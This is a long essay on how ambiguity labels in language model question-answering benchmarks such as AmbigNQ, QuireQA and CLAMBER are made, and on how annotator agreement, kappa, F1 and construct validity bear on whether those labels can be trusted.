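# Annotator disagreement and the validity of ambiguity labels in language model benchmarks

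## How an ambiguity label is made and what it claims

An ambiguity benchmark is a collection of questions or sentences that researchers use to test whether a language model notices when an item has more than one interpretation. Each item has an ambiguity label, which records whether the item is ambiguous, and many datasets also list the accepted interpretations. Researchers score the model by comparing its output with this record. The score therefore depends on both the model and the labels, and readers cannot tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

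*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of this kind called AmbigNQ. It covers 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google's search engine, including "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered at London's Odeon Leicester Square on 4 November 2001 and went on general release in British and American cinemas on 16 November. AmbigNQ labels the question as ambiguous and gives it two readings, one about the premiere and one about the general release, each with its own date.

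It is debatable whether the question is ambiguous. Someone who asks when a film came out almost certainly wants the general release date, so "16 November 2001" would seem a complete answer. But the premiere was also a cinema showing, and Wikipedia gives both dates. If the premiere counts, other dates may count too. British cinemas held previews on 10 and 11 November, the film opened in fifteen more markets a week after its American release, and the video and DVD came out in May 2002. The dataset includes only two of these possible readings.

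Everyday English uses "ambiguous" for several things. Ambiguity in the strict sense means having two or more distinct readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "bat", which names both an animal and a piece of sports equipment. Underspecification means lacking the information needed to fix a single answer, whether or not any word has two meanings. If a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says he will visit "one of my sisters", his meaning is clear, but he hasn't said which city he will visit. Vagueness means having one reading whose boundary is unclear. "Bald" is vague because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

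The Harry Potter question looks more like the sisters example than the bat example. "Come out" seems to have one meaning, roughly "become available to see", but several events fit it. Min and colleagues asked their annotators for every distinct and equally plausible answer, given what Wikipedia contains, without asking them to separate these two kinds of case. Ambiguity in their sense therefore depends on both the question and the evidence. Other datasets use other definitions. When Min and colleagues sorted 100 labelled questions by type, 39 per cent were unclear about which event was meant, such as the informal or the legal wedding of two characters in *Grey's Anatomy*. Another 27 per cent were unclear about a property, for instance whether an episode count includes a bonus episode. Only 23 per cent involved an unclear person or thing. These include the cases closest to "bat", such as the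 name Clay Matthews, which belongs to two American football players, father and son. Smaller shares depended on the type of answer wanted or on the date of asking, and one question could fall under several types.

### The AmbigNQ procedure

Min and colleagues collected the labels in February and March 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They used a qualification test to recruit workers, kept only people who worked on the task full time, and ran a website where workers could dispute a decision.

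A worker called the generator first sees the question and a search box that returns only English Wikipedia pages. The generator finds and copies out every plausible answer. The form has a box headed "Single clear answer?" for questions that have only one. If there are several, the generator writes a disambiguating rewrite for each, which is a minimally edited version of the question that leaves only one reading. For the film, one rewrite adds "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and the other adds "in cinemas".

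The labels depend partly on the instructions, not only on the language of the question. "When does the new family guy season come out?" has a different answer every year. To keep the lists manageable, the instructions told workers to cover up to three of the most recent events before 1 January 2018, so the question has three answers, for seasons 14, 15 and 16. Generators could also skip a question if they found no answer on Wikipedia, or if it seemed ill-formed, too subjective or too ambiguous. The example of a question to skip is "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?" Some of the most open questions could therefore drop out of an ambiguity dataset before anyone labelled them.

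A validator then sees the lists that different generators produced for the same question, along with the Wikipedia pages the generators visited, and can run further searches. The validator marks each list correct or incorrect, or combines the valid parts into a new one. Nobody validated the 37 per cent of questions on which the generators' answers matched exactly. Generators earned 75 cents per question and validators 15, so validation was designed to be quicker than generation.

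Only the 2,002 development and 2,004 test questions went through this full procedure, with two generators and one validator. Each of the 10,036 training questions went to one generator and no validator. If that worker stopped searching after finding one good answer, the question was labelled "clear" and no one else could correct it. The share of questions with several answers is slightly lower in the training data, at 47 per cent compared with just over half in the development data. Min and colleagues attribute this to a single worker finding fewer answers.

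Apart from the tick-box, nobody in this process directly judges whether an item is ambiguous. An item is labelled "ambiguous" if a worker found a second answer that passed whatever checks were made, and "clear" if nobody found one before they stopped looking. The "clear" label therefore doesn't establish that no second reading exists.

### Yes or no, a set, or a distribution

An ambiguity label can be a yes or no, a set of readings, or a distribution over readings. AmbigNQ gives each question a gold set, which is the list of readings and answers that the dataset treats as correct and complete. A yes or no label can be derived from this set by checking whether it contains more than one reading.

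The number of ambiguous questions depends on a counting rule, because annotators' lists can differ in length and a validator may accept more than one. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022), which built a dataset of paragraph-long answers on top of AmbigNQ, started from the 7,207 of 14,042 questions that at least one annotator had identified as ambiguous. In their own statistics, Min and colleagues used the shortest list wherever they had accepted several, and their percentages work out to roughly 6,900 ambiguous questions. If the difference in counting rules explains the gap, about 300 questions change from "clear" to "ambiguous" even though the annotations are the same.

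A distribution keeps more information than a set because it records how common each reading is. If nine of ten people take the film question to be about the cinema release and one takes it to be about the premiere, the label is 0.9 for the release and 0.1 for the premiere, whereas a set would list the two as equals. Min and colleagues describe something similar when they call the single answer in older question-answering datasets a sample from a distribution with several peaks. Their source, an open-domain version of the Natural Questions dataset, has five annotators' answers for each test question, and any two of those answers match only 49.2 per cent of the time, largely because of ambiguous questions. Choosing a cut-off turns a distribution into a set, and counting the readings in a set gives a yes-or-no label, but neither step can be reversed.

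For a set of readings the usual score is F1, which balances two failings: giving wrong answers and leaving out right ones. Say the model gives *m* answers, the gold set holds *n*, and *k* of them match. Precision is *k*/*m*, the share of the model's answers that are in the gold set. Recall is *k*/*n*, the share of the gold set that the model found. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*k* / (*m* + *n*).

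One AmbigNQ question asks where *Snow White and the Huntsman* was filmed, and its gold set has three answers: a beach for the beach scenes, the United Kingdom for the principal photography, and an island for the castle. A model that Min and colleagues trained gave the beach and the United Kingdom, for a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3, and an F1 of 0.80. They also report stricter versions of the score in which a correct answer earns full credit only if the model's rewrite of the question resembles the annotator's.

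F1 says nothing about whether the gold set is right. In the film example, a model could give the cinema date alone or give both dates, and the gold set could likewise hold one date or two:

| Model's answer | F1 if the gold set holds both dates | F1 if it holds only the cinema date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 November and 16 November | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The two models change places when one annotator's decision about the premiere changes.

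### Agreement corrected for chance

It matters whether a second group of annotators would have given the same labels. Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same label. The raw percentage is a poor guide because people who label at random also agree some of the time. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) gives the example of two coders who each put 95 per cent of items into one of two categories without looking at them. They would agree on an average of 90.5 per cent of items (0.95² + 0.05²).

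The usual correction is kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. κ is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Cohen's κ is the common version for two annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates pₑ by taking the share of items each annotator gave a label, multiplying the two shares, and adding up the products for all labels.

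Take 100 invented questions, half of which each annotator calls ambiguous:

| | B: ambiguous | B: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ambiguous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: clear | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 questions, so pₒ = 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

Now take 100 questions of which each annotator calls only ten ambiguous:

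| | B: ambiguous | B: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ambiguous | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: clear | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Raw agreement rises to 0.90, but chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

The fall reflects a real drop in agreement about which questions are ambiguous. The balanced table has 60 questions that at least one annotator called ambiguous, and both annotators called 40 of them ambiguous. The lopsided table has 15 such questions, and both annotators called 5 of them ambiguous. Annotators who agree on only a third of the questions that either of them flagged have not identified ambiguity well, even if they agree on many unambiguous questions. Carletta notes that this kind of ratio has advantages when one category dominates the data.

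Acceptable values of κ are a matter of convention. Carletta reports that in content analysis, the field that studies how people code texts, values above 0.8 are considered good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions, though the standard depends on how the labels will be used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets a lower threshold, with agreement generally acceptable above 0.6. The balanced table has a κ of 0.6, which is right at this threshold but below the older standard's minimum of 0.67.

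Researchers can also compute F1 between two annotators, treating one annotator's list as the gold set for the other. Measured this way, the AmbigNQ generators scored 60.8 against each other on the development questions. This is not equivalent to a κ of about 0.6, because F1 combines precision and recall, which do not correct for chance agreement. *Applying Reliability Metrics to Co-Reference Annotation* shows that precision and recall can mislead for this reason when annotators mark which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. In one worked example, κ was only 0.52.

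### Reliable labels that measure the wrong thing

A high κ is evidence of reliability, meaning that repeating the labelling gives the same labels, but not yet of construct validity, meaning that the labels measure the property researchers say they measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adopt the question "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. A construct is a quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Ambiguity and a model's ability to notice it are both constructs, so researchers have to infer them from something observable, such as the number of answers a worker copied out of Wikipedia.

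Annotators can easily produce labels that are reliable but not valid. If two annotators labelled the AmbigNQ questions from the wording alone, both might mark the Harry Potter question "clear" because they know that films have a release date. They might do the same for hundreds of other questions and reach a κ of 0.9. Many of those labels would still be wrong under AmbigNQ's definition, which counts a question as ambiguous if Wikipedia supports several equally plausible answers. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) states the general rule that validity requires reliability, but coders who share a mistaken interpretation will also agree closely. Results from Min and colleagues suggest that a question's wording reveals little about whether it is ambiguous. They trained a classifier on BERT, an early language model, to predict ambiguity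 from the question alone. It was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for always guessing the more common label.

Conversely, annotators who have a search box and are told to find every answer might agree perfectly that the film question could be asking about the premiere, though hardly anyone who asks it means the premiere. If the benchmark is meant to show whether a model serves the person asking, such labels are reliable but not valid.

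The error in both cases is systematic. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes the usual distinction between random and systematic measurement error. A worker who misclicks or tires early adds random error, which lowers κ because a second worker will seldom make a mistake on the same question. An instruction that misleads every worker in the same way adds systematic error, which leaves κ unchanged or raises it. Agreement statistics are therefore good for detecting careless work but nearly useless for detecting a bad definition.

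Other checks provide evidence about validity, but none settles it, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. Researchers can check whether the labels cover everything the definition includes and nothing else (content validity), and whether they agree with labels for the same property from a different, already trusted procedure (convergent validity). They can also look for signs that the labels track some other property instead (discriminant validity). For example, if obscure questions were labeled "clear" mainly because workers gave up on them sooner, the label would partly measure patience. Finally, researchers can test whether the labels predict something outside the dataset, such as whether people shown a single answer come back to ask for the other one (predictive validity).

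Annotators working for Stelmakh and colleagues partly checked AmbigNQ, because they had to write one coherent paragraph covering all the listed readings of each question. They raised concerns about the validity of the readings for 474 of 6,790 questions (7 per cent). Stelmakh and colleagues dropped those questions but warned that the annotators may have misunderstood some of them.

Such gaps are common across language model benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined the ability they set out to test, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a variant of κ, so the exact percentages are somewhat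 uncertain.

Because the definition of ambiguity is contested, people can object to the same label for different reasons. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) separates disagreement over what a task is from disagreement over how a benchmark measures it. Someone who objects to the Harry Potter label may hold that a question with one sensible reading is not ambiguous, whatever Wikipedia contains. Someone else may accept the AmbigNQ definition but object that the workers missed the November previews. More careful searching would resolve only the second objection.

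F1 penalises a model in the same way whether it overlooked a reading, left out one that hardly anybody intends, or failed to match a faulty gold set, so a low score alone does not show which of these happened. The best model that Min and colleagues built in 2020 reached an F1 of 31.7 on development questions with several answers. They examined 50 of its outputs, on questions with one answer and with several, and found 20 in which it gave only part of the gold set. In 15 of those 20, it gave exactly one answer. For 11 of the 15, they saw no good reason to prefer that answer to the others, which looks like a real failure. For the remaining four, it was arguably the likeliest answer, as when a model names the famous performer of a song and not its little-known writer. In another two of the 50 cases, the gold set itself was wrong.

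## Competing definitions of an ambiguous question

Min and colleagues used AmbigNQ's definition of ambiguity when they found errors in their own gold sets. A question that is ambiguous by that definition can be clear by another dataset's, and researchers currently use at least seven definitions.

### The working definitions

The simplest definition is the linguistic one, under which a question is ambiguous if its words have two or more distinct readings, regardless of its answers. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for one part of its benchmark of about 12,000 queries. Its example is "Tell me about the source of Nile", which could be about the river or a board game of that name.

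AmbigNQ counts answers instead, so two or more equally plausible ones in Wikipedia make a question ambiguous.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, also define ambiguity by a question's answers, but they require at least two valid answers that cannot both hold under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this definition because Atlanta and Tbilisi cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia, while "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. They used this definition to label QuireQA, a set of 4,703 queries drawn from four existing collections.

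AmbiEnt, a dataset that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, defines ambiguity in terms of entailment, in which the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. Each item is a pair of sentences, and it is ambiguous if different readings change whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The label therefore applies to the pair. "Sam saw a bat" is ambiguous when paired with "Sam saw an animal", which follows from only one reading, but not when paired with "Sam saw something", which follows from both.

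Missing information is a broader test. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, call a question underspecified if nobody can settle on a single reading without more context. They distinguish four types:

- a missing component, as in "what's the capital?" with no country named
- an undetermined word or reference, such as "the Giants", who may be a football team or a baseball team
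- an undetermined perspective or level of detail, such as whether the First World War "broke out" in the political or the military sense
- an undetermined standard or preference, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches of 2023

The last type covers most of what philosophers call vagueness, which the linguistic definition leaves out.

The remaining two definitions refer to a language model's knowledge. CLAMBER has a class called "unfamiliar", in which a query is ambiguous if it mentions an entity or fact that is absent from the model's knowledge or contradicts it. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, separate world ambiguity from model ambiguity. A question has world ambiguity if it has more than one correct answer, and model ambiguity if a particular model can give more than one of those answers. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?",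 which has the answers Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question has model ambiguity only for a model with knowledge of both films.

### Five questions under seven definitions

Five questions are enough to separate these definitions:

- "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two readings with different answers.
- "What sport did Clay Matthews play?" has two readings, the father and the son, but one answer, American football.
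- "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" has one reading and several correct answers: a peak, a state and a country.
- "How should I organize my desk?" is an open request with many good answers.
- "What is the latitude of the habitat of inyidiidae?" asks about an organism that researchers made up.

| Definition | Georgia | Clay Matthews | Bristlecone pine | Desk | Inyidiidae |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
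| Several linguistic readings | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Several answers in Wikipedia (AmbigNQ) | Yes | No | Yes | Skipped | Skipped |
| Conflicting answers (QuireQA) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Changed entailment (AmbiEnt) | Depends on the paired sentence | Depends on the paired sentence | No | No | No |
| Missing information (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Unfamiliar to the model (CLAMBER) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
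| Several correct answers known to the model (Tang and colleagues) | If the model knows both | No | If the model knows two levels | Yes, taken literally | No |

Some of these entries are published labels. AmbigNQ labels the pine question ambiguous, and Lee and colleagues relabelled it unambiguous. They also use the Georgia and desk questions to illustrate their own classes, and the inyidiidae question is one of CLAMBER's ambiguous examples. The other entries come from applying each definition as worded, and some are debatable. For instance, AmbiEnt contains statements, so applying its definition to a question requires first turning the question into a statement about what the asker wants to know.

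No two rows are the same. The definitions come closest to full agreement on the Georgia question, which may be why it is such a common example. The Clay Matthews question is ambiguous under definitions that count readings but not under those that count answers. An assistant that replies "American football" without noticing that the name could refer to two men still serves the user well, but it misses a linguistic ambiguity.

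The desk question produces a different split. Huang and colleagues would call it underspecified because it leaves out the person's preferences. Lee and colleagues call it unambiguous because using a drawer organiser and clearing away clutter are compatible suggestions. Under a literal reading of Tang and colleagues' definition, it has world ambiguity because it has more than one correct answer, but they tested only factual questions and database queries, which seldom have many equally good answers.

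### When do two answers conflict?

The case for requiring answers to conflict is practical. A system that treats any difference between answers as ambiguity will ask people who want to find the Colosseum whether they mean the city or the country. Lee and colleagues also do not class a question as ambiguous if all its readings have the same answers, since a system can answer it without asking which reading the user meant.

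To apply the definition, annotators have to decide where one reading ends and another begins. The guidelines for relabelling AmbigNQ put two answers under one reading if a single response could include both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. Annotators therefore merge answers that belong on one list, such as the places where a film was shot, and answers that give the same location at different levels of detail. They also merge answers that describe different aspects of one thing, such as a band and its vocalist when the question asks who sings a song.

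These rules remove several kinds of question that AmbigNQ was built to include. The list rule would make the *Snow White and the Huntsman* question, whose answers are a beach, an island and the United Kingdom, unambiguous. Min and colleagues sorted a sample of questions by type, and in 16 per cent of them the uncertainty is over what kind of answer the person wants. The list rule would also make some of these unambiguous. One example asks who sings "What a Beautiful Name", and the gold set has both the group, Hillsong Live, and its lead singer, Brooke Ligertwood.

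Lee and colleagues applied the rules to a sample of 2,000 AmbigNQ questions. They dropped 321 whose answers change over time, leaving 1,679. Of those, they relabeled 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 from unambiguous to ambiguous. Their figures imply that about 605 of the remaining questions were originally labeled ambiguous, so roughly a third of those lost the label.

The definition is less objective than it looks, because whether two answers conflict "under a single reading" depends on how many readings the question has, which is what the annotator is trying to find out. Asking whether both answers fit into one response doesn't settle the matter, since a response can correctly include almost any answers by labeling them, as in "Atlanta if you mean the state, Tbilisi if you mean the country." Presumably the answers have to fit together without such labels, but some cases are still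 hard. QuireQA counts "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" as ambiguous, with a 1987 date for the animated short and a 1989 date for the prime-time show. By analogy, the question about the Harry Potter film would also be ambiguous, because the film had a premiere and a general release. But someone could just as well call these two aspects of one release and merge them.

Two of the authors tested the consistency of their labels by independently sorting 150 queries into four classes. They agreed on 88 per cent, with a κ of 0.81, just above the 0.8 that content analysts regard as good. However, 50 of the queries belonged to a class that Lee and colleagues call surface-detectable ambiguity, which consists of fragments and noise such as "what is the" and "iuuui". They count these as ambiguous because different ways of completing them would lead to conflicting answers. Most people would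 spot these at a glance. If the two authors agreed on all 50, they agreed on only 82 of the other 100, which involve the contested distinctions. The two also helped to devise the definition, so the result doesn't show how well other people could apply it.

The fragments make up 1,512 of QuireQA's 2,249 ambiguous queries, or about two-thirds, so a program could do well on the ambiguous class largely by recognising fragments.

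To support their definition, Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, to sort the QuireQA queries using one prompt with four sets of ambiguity classes, including their own and CLAMBER's. With their own classes, the model reached an F1 of 75.3 on ambiguous queries and 64.8 on unambiguous ones. With the other three sets, it scored between 65.8 and 69.6 on ambiguous queries and between 17.1 and 36.7 on unambiguous ones. But the correct labels came from their own definition, so a prompt that explains that definition should match them best. The result shows that a model can follow the definition to some extent, but it is not evidence that the definition is better than the others.

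### Wording and evidence

AmbigNQ's labels depend on Wikipedia as well as on the question's wording, so a label can change while the question stays the same. If an editor removed the premiere from the Wikipedia page on the Harry Potter film, AmbigNQ's procedure would label the question about that film "clear".

This helps to explain why the classifier given only the question beat constant guessing by just seven percentage points. Min and colleagues built it as the first stage of a system that classified a question as ambiguous or not, rewrote it if it was, and then looked for answers. The rewrites were fluent but often unrelated to the facts. For *Snow White and the Huntsman*, a film released in 2012, the system produced questions about where filming took place in 2017 and during the first season of the television series. The system reached an F1 of 28.1 on the development questions, while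 a model that read Wikipedia passages before listing its answers reached 39.7.

The seven-point margin suggests that a question's wording helps a little in predicting its label, but it doesn't prove that evidence accounts for the rest. Inconsistent labels would also lower a classifier's accuracy, because it can't learn to predict a label that depends on how long a worker kept searching. The classifier also used BERT, which is far weaker than current models. If the experiment were repeated with a large language model, giving it the question alone wouldn't withhold the evidence, because these models are typically trained on Wikipedia.

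Huang and colleagues refused to turn AmbigNQ's annotations into yes-or-no labels partly because of this dependence on evidence. They were assembling UNDER, a dataset of 855 questions marked as either underspecified or fully specified, and converted labels from three other datasets for it. They objected that AmbigNQ's crowdworkers had no common threshold for how much uncertainty counts, so the annotations were inconsistent with one another. They also objected that the workers, who were told to list every plausible answer in Wikipedia, ended up with a much finer notion of ambiguity that depends heavily on knowledge. Huang and colleagues concluded that automatic conversion would be unreliable without extensive manual checking. They did use some AmbigNQ questions in a separate test set of 150, but only uncontroversial ones that they had verified by hand.

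AmbigNQ's labels may still have entered UNDER through CLAMBER, one of UNDER's three sources. CLAMBER makes the conversion that Huang and colleagues rejected, labeling a question ambiguous if it has several answers in AmbigNQ and unambiguous if it has one. Experts then reviewed CLAMBER's labels, which may have removed some of the inconsistency, but the underlying definition would still be the one based on Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more manual inspection of the converted labels could reduce differences in standards between their sources.

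### Ambiguity relative to a model

Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity from model ambiguity by counting correct answers. For a question *x*, let *W*(*x*) be the set of correct answers and *M*(*x*) the subset that a particular model can give. The question has world ambiguity if *W*(*x*) contains more than one answer, and model ambiguity if *M*(*x*) does. Two readings with the same answer count once. For example, AmbigNQ's annotators wrote six rewrites of "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", but these have only two answers: Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced it, and Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it.

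To find *M*(*x*), the researchers ask the model to answer each disambiguating rewrite in the dataset ten times. An answer goes into the set if at least nine of the ten replies match the dataset's answer. Because *M*(*x*) can contain only answers from the gold set, any reading missing from the gold set is also missing from every model's *M*(*x*).

Like AmbigNQ's definition, world ambiguity depends on the number of answers, but it is narrower. Tang and colleagues exclude cases where a rewrite changes what the question asks. AmbigNQ gives "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" three rewrites for releases at different dates, but they argue that "latest" has one answer and that adding a year produces a new question. They also exclude "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" because it asks two things, each with one answer. They keep "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?"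 because botanists and cooks would give different correct answers.

The model-relative definition is meant for deciding what a model should do. If *M*(*x*) is empty, the model should decline to answer. If it contains one answer, the model should give it, and if it contains two or more, the model should ask which reading the person meant. Tang and colleagues found that more capable models could usually give more of the correct answers, though even the strongest fell well short of the full sets. They also tested several existing methods of detecting ambiguity against the model-relative labels. Most performed close to chance, although earlier studies had reported good results for them against question-based labels. If the earlier results hold, the two kinds of label measure different things.

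Lee and colleagues object that definitions of this kind tie the label to one model's abilities, so it may change whenever someone updates the model. This is a serious problem for a benchmark, because if each model has its own labels, two models can earn the same score on what amount to different tests. A question can also count as "clear" just because the model knows less. Under the model-relative rule, a model that knows only the 2016 *Jungle Book* should answer "Scarlett Johansson", and it gets full credit even though a person who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong name.

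Tang and colleagues present model ambiguity as a complement to world ambiguity, which makes the definition easier to defend than if they had proposed it as a replacement. It is reasonable to test whether a model behaves sensibly given the information it has, as long as someone also tests how much information it has.

CLAMBER's "unfamiliar" class and the definition from Tang and colleagues both depend on what the model knows, but they treat missing knowledge in opposite ways. If a question mentions an entity the model has never encountered, CLAMBER counts the question as ambiguous and expects the model to ask about the entity. Under Tang and colleagues' definition, a question is not ambiguous for a model that has no correct answer, and the model should decline to answer.

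### What CLAMBER combines

CLAMBER combines more definitions under one label than any other dataset discussed here. Zhang and colleagues wanted a comprehensive benchmark because earlier work had tested models on one or two kinds of ambiguity at a time. They defined eight classes and filled them from seven existing datasets.

| Class | Source | What makes an item ambiguous | Ambiguous items | Clear items |
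|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | ALCUNA | It mentions an invented entity | 684 | 547 |
| Contradiction | AmbiTask | Its worked examples fit two different rules | 600 | 600 |
| Lexical | AmbER, AmbiPun | A name or a pun word has several meanings | 815 | 921 |
| Semantic | AmbiCoref | A pronoun could refer to either of two people | 400 | 400 |
| Whom, when, where, what | AmbigQA, Dolly | It has several recorded answers, or GPT-4 flagged it and people confirmed the flag | 3,283 | 3,884 |

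The items in these classes have little in common. ALCUNA makes up new entities by altering the attributes of real ones, and Zhang and colleagues chose it so that the entities would be unfamiliar to every model. A question about inyidiidae is labeled ambiguous because the organism is made up, while "Is Mozambique a geographic distribution of Mantodea?" is labeled unambiguous because Mantodea, the praying mantises, are real. The model clarification for the first is "Can you please provide more information about 'inyidiidae'?", which doesn't offer a choice between readings because there are none to choose from.

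The "contradiction" items require inferring a hidden rule from labelled examples. In one, "The critic is in the restaurant" is labelled X, "The butterfly is in the river" is labelled Y, and the task is to label "The boar is in the theatre". The answer is Y if the rule is that X marks a human, but X if the rule is that X marks an indoor location. The examples are consistent with each other but too few to identify the rule, so the item tests reasoning from examples as much as sensitivity to language.

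In the "semantic" class, the model must identify who a pronoun refers to. In one item, Matthew bought Joshua a pizza after he asked for more food, and the question is who asked. The label is "ambiguous", though many readers would probably say Joshua, since people tend to buy food for whoever asked for it. In the clear counterpart, Matthew made Joshua a pizza before he submitted the order.

The four classes for missing details contain 57 per cent of the ambiguous items. These items include AmbigQA questions with several answers and requests such as "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" and "Tell me how to reach New York". The four classes share one pool of clear items because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to write clear questions for each class separately.

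Every question in the earlier table could count as ambiguous under at least one of CLAMBER's categories. Georgia and Clay Matthews are names with several meanings, the pine question has several answers in AmbigQA, the desk question leaves out personal details, and the inyidiidae question is already in CLAMBER.

Zhang and colleagues checked these labels extensively, but their checks don't establish whether the classes belong together. They recruited eight language experts and kept the five who passed a test on 50 items. Four of them reviewed each item and the fifth consolidated their verdicts. The experts discussed disagreements and discarded items on which they still differed significantly. Two of the authors then examined 50 items from each class, 400 in all, and judged 92.4 per cent of the labels correct.

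That leaves roughly 30 errors in the 400 items, a respectable rate if the check was sound. However, the experts saw the existing label before giving their own view, and it is easier to accept a doubtful label than to reach it independently. Discarding unresolved items also removes the cases that show where the definition fails. Zhang and colleagues don't report a chance-corrected agreement figure for the ambiguity labels. Their Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70, a measure similar to κ, comes from a separate exercise in which three people rated clarifying questions that models had written.

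The reviewers mainly checked whether each item fitted CLAMBER's taxonomy. An expert can correctly confirm that the inyidiidae question belongs in the "unfamiliar" class without believing that it has two readings.

A single score could still be reasonable for measuring how often a model asks a question when it should, since all eight classes represent situations in which, according to Zhang and colleagues, a model should ask before it answers. The classes would then be grouped by the need for clarification, which is different from having several readings.

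Even on that understanding, the score combines different abilities. Recognising an invented organism requires knowledge of what exists, and detecting an unclear pronoun requires attention to the sentence. Suppose one model flags every ambiguous item in the "unfamiliar" and "contradiction" classes and half of those in the other six, while a second flags every one in the "lexical" and "semantic" classes and half of the rest. CLAMBER's test sample has 200 ambiguous items in each class, so both models would catch 62.5 per cent of them, although only the second reliably flags questions in which a word has two meanings.

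In the published results, the models rank differently from class to class, which suggests that the eight classes don't all depend on a single ability. This evidence is weak, because the classes also differ in their proportions of clear items, and different proportions favour different guessing habits, but it is still a good reason to report the classes separately.

### Different definitions for different uses

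Researchers do not have to agree on one definition, because different applications need different ones. A translator needs to know that "bat" has two meanings even if the difference would never affect the answer to a question. A search engine that gives short answers needs to detect when those answers conflict, because a short answer can then mislead. AmbigNQ's broader definition suits a system that writes a full paragraph covering everything a reader may want to know. Lee and colleagues reject that definition for their own purposes but say that it works well for producing rewritten questions with their answers. An assistant about to buy a present needs to detect missing information, whether or not any word is ambiguous.

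This defence is sound, but it limits what a benchmark score can show. A low score on AmbigNQ is evidence that a model misses answers that Wikipedia supports, but not by itself that the model cannot recognise ambiguity, since many of the questions have only one linguistic reading. To make the broader claim, researchers need similar results on labels based on several definitions.

The defence also requires a benchmark's creators to say what they left out. QuireQA excludes questions whose answers change over time and questions that depend on who is asking, such as "What's my IP address?" Lee and colleagues reasonably left these out to keep the correct labels stable, but as a result QuireQA doesn't measure whether a model can detect when it needs the date or the user's circumstances to answer.

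Anyone who combines datasets has to relabel the items under one definition, since matching labels with similar names isn't enough. For example, a detector that perfectly reproduced the original AmbigNQ labels on all 1,679 questions that Lee and colleagues relabelled would be wrong on 221 of them under the new labels, and its F1 on the ambiguous class would fall from 1.00 to about 0.78. Some of the 221 changes correct mistakes, such as a competing reading that the first annotators overlooked, but most reflect the decision that different answers alone don't make a question ambiguous.

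## What disagreement between annotators shows

Annotators who use the same definition still disagree about some items. Researchers often treat disagreement as a sign that an item is ambiguous and agreement as a sign that it is clear. For example, *Embracing Ambiguity* (Meissner, Thumwanit et al., 2021) counts how many of five annotators chose each label for an item and calls the resulting proportions an "ambiguity distribution".

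Labels alone don't establish whether an item is ambiguous. Disagreement between annotators shows that they read the words differently, and so that the item is ambiguous, only if we assume that nobody made a mistake, everyone had the same knowledge, and everyone applied the labels by the same standard. To conclude from agreement that an item is clear, we have to assume that somebody would have noticed any second reading and chosen a different label because of it.

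Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task behind AmbiEnt. Annotators read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Researchers in these studies usually infer ambiguity from how the labels vary, rather than asking annotators to judge it.

### Disagreement without ambiguity

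*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) traces disagreement to the item, the available labels or the worker. Ambiguity is only one way an item can cause disagreement.

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to explain every label they chose. In one item, the premise is that an unnamed group made little effort to convert people in Asia, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest the speaker does not understand. Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so this annotator was probably thinking of a different item. At least a month later, all four annotators rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

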